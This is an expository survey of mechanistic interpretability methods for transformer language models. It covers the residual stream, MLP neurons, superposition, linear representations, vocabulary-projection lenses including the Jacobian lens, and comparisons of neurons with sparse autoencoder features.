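# How features, neurons, embeddings and tensor decompositions relate in the interpretation of language models

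## What each method examines inside a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers try to break the network into parts that a person can understand one at a time, but they have not agreed on what those parts are in a language model. Some translate the model's internal vectors back into words. Others study its neurons one by one, or train a second network to find recurring patterns (features) in its internal activity. Still others factor the model's weights, rather than its activity, into simpler matrices or tensors. They all study transformers, but they differ in which part of the model they examine and in what they count as a single piece.

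### One token's path through a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The model's embedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each vector is a list of numbers, with hundreds in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. If the text so far ends in "Barack", the model's computation at that position starts from the vector for "Barack".

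*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the computation after the embedding as a running sum, called the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) adopts the same description. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer. Each layer computes a new vector from the stream and adds it back. No layer overwrites the stream, although a layer can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative. At any depth, the stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

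Attention layers carry information from one position to another. Each contains several attention heads. A head at the position of "Barack" compares a query vector from that position with a key vector from every position up to and including it, which gives each position a score. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the stream vectors at those positions, multiplies it by its own matrix, and adds the result to the stream at "Barack". If the text mentions an inauguration a few words earlier, that fact can reach the position where the model makes its prediction only through attention, because MLP layers process each position separately.

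After the last block, the model rescales the stream vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. Each row yields a logit, the raw score of its token, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes these probabilities as softmax(W_U LN(h)), where h is the final stream vector, LN the rescaling and W_U the unembedding matrix. Since h is a sum and matrix multiplication distributes over sums, each logit is the sum of one contribution from the embedding and one from every head and every MLP layer. A transformer with no blocks would pass each token's embedding directly to the unembedding matrix, so the best it could learn is a table of which token tends to follow which. Elhage and colleagues give "Obama" after "Barack" as an example of what this direct path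 supplies.

Every layer applies layer normalisation before reading the stream. This rescaling subtracts the average of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies by learned constants. Everything except the division is a fixed linear operation, apart from a constant offset, so analysts absorb it into the next weight matrix. The divisor changes from input to input, so formulas that split a logit into contributions hold only if the analyst fixes the divisor at its value for the input being studied.

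### An MLP layer as a sum over neurons

Leaving out constant offsets, an MLP layer computes

output = D φ(E x).

Here x is the stream vector at one position. The matrix E turns x into a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long. Then φ, a simple nonlinear function, acts on each number separately, and the matrix D brings the list back to the width of the stream. A common choice of φ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

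Write eᵢ for row i of E and dᵢ for column i of D, and the same formula becomes

output = φ(e₁·x) d₁ + φ(e₂·x) d₂ + … + φ(eₙ·x) dₙ.

Each term is one neuron's contribution. The dot product eᵢ·x measures how far x points along the neuron's reading weights eᵢ, and φ converts the result into the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds its writing vector dᵢ, scaled by the activation, to the stream. Ferrando and colleagues describe a comparison with key-value memory, in which the reading weights are a pattern to match and the writing vector is the content to retrieve.

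Many current models, including the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, use a gated version in which each neuron has two sets of reading weights. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) gives the neuron's activation as σ(g)·u, where g and u are the dot products of x with the two sets of weights and σ is a nonlinear function. The layer's output is still a sum over neurons. Without σ, each neuron multiplies its two dot products, and the result is a bilinear layer.

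### Weights, activations and bases

The entries of E and D are weights, which are set in training and then stay the same for every text. The stream vector x and the outputs of φ are activations, which exist only while the model processes an input and differ from token to token. A researcher can factor a weight matrix without running the model, but finding out what a neuron usually responds to requires a body of text, and the answer depends on the text used. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) raises two related open questions about sparse autoencoders, the networks that learn features from activations: how much their results depend on the dataset, and how they behave on inputs unlike it.

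A direction is a vector with its length ignored. Reading along a direction means taking a vector's dot product with it, and writing along it means adding a multiple of it to the vector. A basis is a set of directions, as many as there are dimensions, such that every vector is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. A computer stores a vector as coordinates in one of infinitely many possible bases.

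In theory, no basis of the residual stream is special. One could rotate every vector that enters the stream, build the opposite rotation into every matrix that reads from it, and have a model with different weights but identical behaviour. This does not work in the hidden layer of an MLP, because of the nonlinearity. For example, ReLU turns the hidden values (1, −1) into (1, 0), a vector of length 1. Rotating them by 45° first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged at length √2. No later rotation can turn one result into the other, because rotations preserve length. The neuron coordinates are therefore special, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such a basis privileged. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will. However, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer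 Residual Stream*, examined evidence that individual coordinates of the residual stream also stand out in trained models, and tentatively attributed this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

Any weight matrix can also be written as a sum of rank-one matrices, each the outer product of two vectors. The outer product of u and v has uᵢvⱼ in row i and column j, so (1, 2) and (3, 4) give a matrix with rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). This outer product maps x to (v·x)u, so the component of x along v determines how much of u it outputs. An active ReLU neuron with input weights eᵢ and output weights dᵢ contributes (eᵢ·x)dᵢ, which is the outer product of dᵢ and eᵢ applied to x. On any single input, a ReLU layer therefore acts as the sum of the outer products of its active neurons.

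A tensor is an array with any number of indices, though the word usually implies more than two. A vector has one index, a matrix has two, and a third-order tensor has three. The simplest third-order tensors are outer products of three vectors, with entries uᵢvⱼwₖ, and all others are sums of these. Third-order tensors are useful for describing a layer that multiplies two linear functions of the same input. Each output then depends on pairs of input coordinates, so the tensor needs one number for each combination of an output and two input coordinates. This describes bilinear layers exactly, which is why *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) could decompose their weights without using any inputs.

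### Three features in two dimensions

"Feature" has no agreed definition. In "Toy Models of Superposition", Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind, though they acknowledged that it is slightly circular. In everyday use, researchers apply the word more loosely to a property of the input, such as being written in French, that they think the model represents, usually as a direction in activation space.

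A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The residual stream does look crowded. If each block has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, the first 25 blocks of a 50-block model have 100 times as many, and all of them write to the stream.

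The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a plane. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case with three directions of length one at 120° to each other. In coordinates these can be

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

If the features have strengths f₁, f₂ and f₃, none of them negative, the stored vector is h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃. Any two of the directions have a dot product of −0.5, so reading feature 1 back gives

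w₁·h = f₁ − 0.5f₂ − 0.5f₃.

The first term is the signal, and the other two are interference. ReLU can clean up some of it.

| Strengths of the three features | Stored vector h | Three dot-product readings | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, −1, −1) | (2, 0, 0) |
| (2, 1, 0) | (1.5, 0.87) | (1.5, 0, −1.5) | (1.5, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

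A feature that is active alone is recovered exactly. When features 1 and 2 are active together, the reading of feature 1 is too low and the reading of feature 2 is zero, but a more laborious method can still recover both. The three directions sum to zero, so strengths of (2 + c, 1 + c, c) produce the same h for every c. Among the combinations without negative strengths, the one with the fewest active features is (2, 1, 0), which is correct. In the last row, three active features produce the same h as none, so no method can recover them. Shi and colleagues therefore include the decoder in their definition of superposition, which requires that the features' directions overlap and that some single decoder recover each feature to within a stated tolerance. To read features, Bricken and colleagues chose a simple one-pass encoder, partly because they were concerned that a stronger search might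 recover features that the model itself cannot access.

Superposition causes little interference when features are sparse, that is, rarely active. If each of the three features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then two or more coincide on only about 1% of the inputs where any is active. Overlaps can also be much smaller in spaces with many dimensions. For three directions in a plane, the largest overlap is at best 0.5, which is the minimum given by the Welch bound. For 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is only about 0.015.

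If the two coordinates of the plane were neurons, the first would vary with all three features and the second with two of them, so superposition makes neurons polysemantic. But polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition. If two features lie on perpendicular axes and both are rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, yet the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. Bricken and colleagues found that the training objective can also make neurons polysemantic. For example, suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and faces four equally likely, mutually exclusive situations, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours a neuron that fires in two.

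### Many descriptions of one layer

If three feature directions in the plane sum to zero, strengths of (2, 1, 0) and (2.5, 1.5, 0.5) describe the same vector, and the only reason to choose the first is a preference for fewer active features. Weights can also be decomposed in more than one way. For example, the two-by-two identity matrix is the sum of the outer products of (1, 0) and (0, 1) with themselves, and rotating both vectors by the same angle gives the same sum. Because a model's activations and weights fit more than one description, a researcher has to add a criterion for choosing among them.

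Neuron analysis uses the basis that the activation function φ privileges. Reading through the vocabulary compares each vector with the vectors for the model's tokens. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, only a few of which are active at once, and a transcoder applies the same sparsity to the map from an MLP layer's input to its output. Standard matrix factoring orders rank-one terms by how much of the matrix each accounts for, while a tensor decomposition typically looks for a small number of such terms. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into rank-one pieces chosen so that few are needed on any one input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) adds a remainder, the Δ-component, so that the pieces and remainder sum to the original weights.

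These descriptions also differ in whether they are exact, meaning that they reproduce the weights or the output without error. Faithfulness is stricter because it requires a description to follow the steps the model uses to compute the output. A transcoder could closely match an MLP layer's output but compute it in different steps. The sum over neurons is exact and follows the model's own steps, but it may still be uninterpretable if most of the neurons are polysemantic.

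| Method | Object examined | Unit returned | Data needed? | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading through the vocabulary | A stream vector, or a vector taken from the weights | A list of tokens with scores | One input for a stream vector, none for weights | Only for direct contributions to the logits, with the normalisation divisor fixed |
| Neuron analysis | The hidden layer of an MLP | A neuron, with its reading weights and writing vector | None to list the neurons, a body of text to see what they respond to | Yes, if all neurons are kept |
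| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one place in the model | A dictionary feature | Yes, a large sample of activations | No, it leaves a reconstruction error |
| Transcoder | The map from an MLP layer's input to its output | A dictionary feature that reads the input and writes to the output | Yes, a large sample of inputs and outputs | No, it leaves an error in the output |
| Matrix factoring | A weight matrix, or a product of several | A rank-one term | No | Yes, if all terms are kept |
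| Tensor decomposition of a bilinear layer | The layer's third-order tensor | A rank-one term or an eigenvector | No | The tensor is exact; a shortened list of terms usually is not |
| Parameter decomposition | Weight matrices, together with their use on many inputs | A parameter subcomponent | Yes | For the weights, counting the remainder; not for the short list of pieces used on one input |

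## Reading internal vectors through the vocabulary

The unembedding matrix turns the final stream vector into token scores. It can also turn any other vector of the same length into token scores, whether the vector comes from a middle layer or from the weights. The highest-scoring tokens serve as a rough translation of the vector. This kind of embedding analysis takes little compute because it uses only parts the model already has. However, it assumes that directions in the stream have consistent meanings, and that earlier layers use the same directions as the output.

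### Directions between words

The idea that directions have meanings goes back to work on word embeddings. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues observed in recurrent networks that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". Adding a fixed male-to-female vector to "king" should give a vector close to "queen". To answer analogy questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", researchers compute b − a + c and pick the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result (the dot product of the two vectors after scaling each to length one). The pattern holds less widely than the "king" and "queen" example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that the GloVe word vectors reportedly scored 75% on analogy tests but below 30% on a larger benchmark, BATS.

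The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea from words to features in general. Its strong form holds that networks represent every feature as a direction, and its weak form that they represent some features this way. The strong form has counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak form is hard to refute, because any feature that isn't linear can count as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that a testable claim must name the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. They say it must also state whether the direction only lets a researcher predict the feature or the model uses it to compute its output.

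In a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, the choice of feature greatly affected how accurately probes could read the board. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes, classifiers that read a property from a weighted sum of activations, to tell black pieces from white. The probes were right only 62–75% of the time. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth of seven layers.

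### Cosine similarity depends on the coordinates

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same. This difference matters when a researcher measures the angle between two directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that a model's predictions depend only on the dot products between the final stream vector for a text and the unembedding vectors, and many sets of vectors give the same dot products.

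For example, suppose that two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) among the unembedding vectors, and that the text has the vector (2, 3). Replacing every unembedding vector (a, b) with (a + b, b) and every text vector (p, q) with (p, q − p) changes the concept directions to (1, 0) and (1, 1) and the text vector to (2, 1). The text vector's dot products with the two concepts are still 2 and 3, so the model makes the same predictions, but the cosine similarity of the two concepts rises from 0 to 0.71. The training objective depends on these vectors only through the predictions, so it doesn't favor either version.

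To choose an inner product (a rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles), Park and colleagues required that concepts which can vary independently have perpendicular directions. Language and gender qualify, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian do not, because a switch to French rules out a switch to Russian. They also assumed that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one such concept gives no information about its value on the other. One inner product that fits these conditions is

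⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ C⁻¹ b,

where C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. If a matrix A changes the coordinates, C becomes ACAᵀ, and the changes cancel:

(Aa)ᵀ (ACAᵀ)⁻¹ (Ab) = aᵀ C⁻¹ b.

Angles measured this way are therefore the same in every coordinate system. In d dimensions, the conditions leave d numbers free, so they do not determine a unique inner product. Park and colleagues set all d numbers to one and acknowledged that they had no principle for doing so.

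This "causal inner product" also connects reading a concept with changing it. If g is the male-to-female direction among the unembedding vectors, its dot product with a text's vector gives the log-odds of "queen" over "king", up to a positive factor. Adding C⁻¹g to the text's vector raises "queen" relative to "king" but does not change any independent concept with direction k, because the vector's dot product with k changes by kᵀC⁻¹g, which is zero by construction.

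Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. For each word pair, they compared the difference between the two unembedding vectors with the average difference for the concept's other pairs. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences aligned much better than those of 100,000 random word pairs. They also added the male-to-female vector after the text "Long live the". At a strength of 0.1, "Queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word, and at 0.3 "king" was no longer in the top five.

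They also found that most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, but this is weaker evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* points out that the new inner product is applied in practice by multiplying by C^(−1/2), which pushes all the vocabulary vectors apart. Random directions in high dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, and in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions the cosine similarity of two such directions has a standard deviation of only about 0.02. The critique found the same near-perpendicularity for made-up categories of unrelated objects, for an untrained, random unembedding matrix, and for joy and sadness, which one would expect to be opposed.

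The critique weakens some claims about clusters just as much. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* represents categories, such as kinds of animal, as polytopes whose corners are the members' vectors, and estimates vectors for more than 900 related concepts. But random categories also form such shapes. By contrast, the alignment of word pairs in LLaMA-2 is measured against random pairs, so high dimensionality alone does not explain it, and the steering result does not depend on whether near-perpendicularity is surprising.

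All of this theory concerns the last layer, where the unembedding matrix acts directly. Lee and colleagues point out that in experiments, linear representations tend to be clearest in middle layers, and that nobody has yet explained why.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens applies the model's final step to the stream vector h at a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. It normalises h, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U and ranks the tokens by score.

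In a toy model with a two-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of three tokens and no normalisation, the vector h at a middle layer is (0.5, 2). The remaining layers add (h₂ − h₁, h₁ − h₂) = (1.5, −1.5), so the final vector is (2, 0.5).

| Token | Unembedding row | Logit lens at the middle layer | Model's final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 0.5, or 18% | 2, or 81% |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2, or 81% | 0.5, or 18% |
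| the | (−1, −1) | −2.5, or 1% | −2.5, or 1% |

The lens gives "dog", although the model goes on to predict "cat". The prediction might have changed from "dog" to "cat" in the later layers. Or the middle layer might use the second coordinate for "cat", and the later layers might move that information to the coordinate that the unembedding matrix uses for "cat". The second case is an example of drift, where the same content has different directions at different depths. The logit lens cannot distinguish these cases. It works best in late layers, because few layers remain to change the stream.

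The tuned lens is meant to correct for drift by learning a linear map for each layer's vector. Training keeps the model's own weights fixed and fits the map so that applying the unembedding matrix to its output gives the model's final probabilities. In the example, training could find the map that swaps the two coordinates, and the lens would then give "cat".

But a map that predicts the output well doesn't necessarily show how the model produces it. Suppose that two coordinates always have the same value in the training text and that later layers use only the first. The tuned lens could use either one, since both predict the output equally well. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found a related problem on prompts where the model has to work out an unstated intermediate fact. The tuned lens tended to show the final answer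 instead of that fact. Gurnee and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, considered the tuned lens less useful than the simpler logit lens for studying internal computation.

### From activations to weights

A neuron's writing vector has the same length as the stream, so it can also be multiplied by the unembedding matrix. In the three-token example, the writing vector (−1, 2) gives scores of −1 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and −1 for "the". If the neuron's activation is 3, it directly adds 6 to the logit of "dog" and subtracts 3 from each of the others. The scores show which tokens a neuron promotes without any input text, though the amount depends on its activation on a given text. Geva and colleagues used this approach in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) to describe an MLP layer's output as a sum of such promotions.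 If neurons work as key-value memories, the list of promoted tokens is an interpretation of the value.

The scores describe only the neuron's direct effect on the output. A neuron in an early layer may matter mainly through its effect on later layers. In gated layers, a neuron's activation can also be negative, in which case the neuron suppresses the tokens at the top of its list and promotes those at the bottom.

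*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar et al., 2022) extended the projection to all of a transformer's parameters. Taking the dot product of a neuron's reading weights with each token's vector turns the weights into a list of tokens. An attention head becomes a table with one row and one column per token. Its entry for "France" and "Paris", for example, estimates how much the head raises the logit of "Paris" when it attends to "France". This was an early attempt to describe neurons and attention heads in the same terms, as lists or tables of tokens.

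Expressing a model's parts as tokens does not make them simpler. LLaMA-2 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the table for a single attention head has about a billion entries, computed from only about a million weights. Researchers therefore need a way to search or compress the table, for instance by translating only the singular vectors of the weight matrix into tokens. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes a method called MAPS, which checks the table for known relations, such as country to capital or word to antonym, and measures how strongly the head implements each one. The translation also has the same weakness as the logit lens, because it compares weights from every depth with the same token vectors.

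Promoted tokens can also supplement the more common way of describing a neuron or dictionary feature, which is to have another language model summarize the texts that activate it. A neuron that responds to "inauguration" might promote the names of presidents, which a summary of its inputs would miss. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) proposed describing units by their effect on the output. According to Feldhus and Kopf, the study covered Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, along with sparse autoencoders for these models, and used GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions. The researchers tested whether a description predicted which inputs activated the unit and whether it predicted the effect of intervening on the unit, and a description could pass either test and fail the other.

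### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, working at the AI company Anthropic, built their lens from causal effects instead of a trained fit. If one slightly changes a stream vector at a middle layer, the final vectors at that position and later ones change too. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change, with one entry for each pair of a middle-layer coordinate and a final coordinate. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages this matrix over 1,000 prompts and over all pairs of positions where the second is the same as the first or comes after it:

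J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t.

The J-lens then ranks tokens by softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)), where h_ℓ is the stream vector at layer ℓ. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix would give the logit lens. In the "cat" and "dog" example, J is the matrix that swaps the coordinates. If later layers do not use a coordinate, it passes unchanged to the final vector, so its column in J has a 1 in its own row and zeros elsewhere. The J-lens therefore counts only that coordinate's direct effect on the logits, however well the coordinate predicts the output. Averaging over many contexts is meant to separate a general tendency to mention a concept from how the model uses it in one prompt.

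Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction for one token, and researchers can use it to intervene on the model's activations as well as to read them. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 has "spider" among its J-lens tokens at middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" component of the residual stream with an "ant" component, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept produced the answer that fits the new concept in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

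The "ant" direction might already contain some of the answer "6". To test this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate with swapping the answer itself at different depths. The intermediate swaps took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model computes the answer from the intermediate.

The researchers also tested whether the J-lens directions affect the model's answers more than the rest of its representation does. For each intermediate concept, they averaged activations over several prompts that implied it and subtracted the average over all the intermediate concepts. They then approximated the resulting vector as a sum of 25 J-lens directions with no negative weights. This sum usually accounted for only 10–15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6%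 when the researchers held the J-lens components at their original values.

Some of this difference arises because the lens selects directions by their average effect on the output. Besides blocking a route, holding the original components in place might also push the model back toward its original answer. Still, the swaps show that small components with readable names can redirect a multi-step computation, which a list of plausible tokens could not show by itself.

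### Early layers and information without a token

In roughly the first third of the model, J-lens readings are mostly noise. In Sonnet 4.5, they become coherent about 38% of the way through the layers. In the last 8% or so, they switch to showing the next token, and the J-lens and the logit lens largely agree. The poor early readings could mean the lens fails there, or that the early layers have not yet computed anything the model could put into words.

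An experiment that does not depend on the lens gives some support to the second explanation. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the embedding of a country's name with varying mixtures of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% depth onward, they stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. So the computation seems to change at that depth, though earlier layers could still contain meaningful content that the lens misses.

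The J-lens also misses information in the middle layers. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with fixed-width lines, it broke lines at about the right column, so it must have tracked their length. No number tokens appeared in the J-lens readings, and swapping the number directions did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line instead, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer. Someone using the lens during the first task could wrongly conclude that the model was not keeping count.

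Even when a token appears in the readings, the model might not be using it. With a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared both when the model continued the text and when it named a famous author who wrote in that language. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the author from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish.

The standard J-lens also has only one direction per token, so it can only approximate concepts that take several tokens to express. At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 J-lens directions are active beyond what random directions would account for. Together they never explain more than 10% of the activation variance, and most of the rest has no obvious translation into single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction of sparse autoencoder features write in directions that align with the part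 the J-lens can read. The other features were mainly about syntax and bookkeeping.

In the middle layers, the next MLP layer amplifies J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random directions, while it amplifies the writing vectors of individual neurons about as much as random ones. In some of these layers, the autoencoder features most aligned with the J-lens are amplified more than the J-lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that those features may be closer to the directions the model actually uses, since an autoencoder feature does not have to correspond to a single token.

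## Neurons as units of analysis

Single neurons look like poor units for interpretation because their writing vectors are only weakly amplified. But they have an advantage over any learned direction, because they are the coordinates in which the model applies its nonlinearity. They are also already part of the model, so researchers don't have to train anything to find them.

### What the nonlinearity fixes

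A ReLU layer tolerates only two changes of hidden coordinates. One can list the neurons in a different order, or multiply a neuron's reading weights by a positive number c and divide its writing vector by c:

φ(c e·x) (d / c) = φ(e·x) d.

The architecture determines the list of neurons, apart from their order and scale. Because the scale is arbitrary, a large activation does not imply a large effect, which also depends on the length of the neuron's writing vector.

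In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva and colleagues made the comparison with key-value memory precise by writing the MLP layer as f(xKᵀ)V. Each row of K is a neuron's reading weights (the key), and the matching row of V is its writing vector (the value). An older design called a neural memory computes softmax(xKᵀ)V, which differs only in the nonlinearity. Softmax makes the weights on the keys sum to one, so if two keys match equally well and no others match, each gets a weight of one half. In an MLP layer, both neurons can be fully active, and a ReLU layer can also retrieve nothing if no key matches.

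In gated layers, where the activation is a = σ(g)·u, the key consists of the gate weights, which produce g, and the input weights, which produce u. A common σ is Swish, which multiplies g by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with g. If g = 3 and u = 2, the activation is about 5.7. If u = −2, it is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its writing vector from the stream. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, note that Swish is also slightly negative when g is negative, so g = −1 and u = 2 give about −0.5. They found neurons for which these small reversed activations mattered. A gated neuron can therefore have two meanings, one for each sign of its activation. Which sign counts as positive is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both the input weights and the writing vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged.

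### How researchers study a neuron

To interpret a neuron, researchers usually start by running the model on a large body of text and collecting the passages that activate the neuron most. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the next step by having GPT-4 describe neurons of GPT-2 XL from such passages. GPT-4 then used each description alone to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and they scored the description by how well the predictions matched the actual activations. Choi and colleagues (2024) generated 20 descriptions per neuron for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and kept the one that best helped a specially trained model predict the activations. They described positive and negative activations separately.

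A description drawn from ordinary text can miss what a neuron does in a particular task. For example, the description of one neuron in Llama refers to years in discussions of US presidents, with example years ending in 7. In addition problems, the same neuron helps produce the answer when the sum ends in 7.

Sparse probing starts from a concept instead of a neuron. The researcher trains a classifier to detect the concept from the activations of only a few neurons. High accuracy shows that those neurons carry the information, though the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and observe the effect on the model. Mean ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its average over a dataset. Setting the activation to zero is simpler, but can disrupt the model simply because zero is an unusual value for that neuron. Steering multiplies the activation by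 a chosen factor.

Using only the weights of 12 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, Gerstner and Schütze measured the cosine similarity between each neuron's input weights and its writing vector. In early-middle layers the typical value was positive, so neurons tended to strengthen the direction they detected. In late layers it was negative, so neurons tended to remove that direction. This measurement shows how a neuron changes the direction it detects, but not which concept that direction represents.

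### Why the field turned to dictionaries

The main objection to using neurons as units of analysis is that many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two examples from the image classifier ResNet50. One neuron responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Clock faces and combination locks both have round dials, so some of the apparent polysemanticity may come from the labels people give the images.

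*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a neuron is polysemantic only if two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and intervening on those activations affects the model's behaviour for both. A list of top-activating texts can provide evidence only for the first condition.

The second objection is that a concept may be spread over many neurons, so that even a neuron with a clear meaning represents only part of it. Gerstner and Schütze recount that Millidge and Black (2022) factored the weights of MLP layers and often found interpretable directions that matched no single neuron. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) took the middle position that interpretable features correspond to small combinations of neurons and sometimes to just one.

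Superposition explains both objections, and one remedy was to use sparse dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues found their dictionary features easier to interpret than the neurons of the same small model. Another remedy was to train the model differently. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* starts from the view that most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions, and describes language models trained with the vast majority of their weights set to zero. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the neurons in the resulting circuits often match natural concepts, but greater sparsity makes the model less capable.

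Researchers can show that dictionary features are better than neurons only by scoring both in the same way. Evidence that many neurons are polysemantic is not enough, and few researchers had made the comparison systematically before 2025.

### Neurons scored as dictionary features

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested neurons with SAEBench, a set of tests built for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They treated a neuron's activation as a feature's activation and its writing vector as the feature's decoder direction. They compared the neurons with publicly available SAEs trained on MLP outputs in five models (Gemma-2 2B and 9B, Llama-3.1 8B, GPT-2 and Pythia-70M). They also tested a version that kept only the ten most active neurons at each token, and used a randomly initialised model as a baseline.

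These are some of the results for layer 13 of Gemma-2 2B:

| Units | Description score | Sparse probing accuracy | Absorption (lower is better) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.782 | 0.846 | 0.087 | 0.699 |
| Transcoder features | 0.790 | 0.854 | 0.025 | 0.637 |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.827 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.160 |
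| Neurons of a random model | 0.679 | 0.798 | 0.007 | 1.000 |

The description score measures how well a language model can summarise the texts that activate a unit and then use that summary to predict where else the unit is active. Absorption measures how much a simple concept, such as words starting with S, is split across several units. Ye and colleagues concluded that neurons and SAE features are about equally interpretable, though SAEs had a slight but consistent advantage in the description score.

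The random baseline makes some of these comparisons less informative. Random neurons also score almost zero on absorption, so a low score does not show that the trained neurons represent simple concepts well. Random neurons also reach 80% in sparse probing, which leaves little room for any method to score much higher. The description score separates the methods more clearly. SAE features beat the random model by 0.10, the ten most active neurons by 0.09, and all neurons by only 0.03. However, the ten most active neurons explain only 16% of the variance of the layer's output, compared with 70% for the SAE. In Llama, the corresponding figures are 24% and 59%. In these tests, neurons could nearly match SAEs in how easily they are described or surpass them in completeness, but not both at once.

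Dictionary features also separated correlated properties, such as gender and profession, better than neurons did. SAE features scored 0.17 on this test and neurons 0.04, though Ye and colleagues found the test highly unstable.

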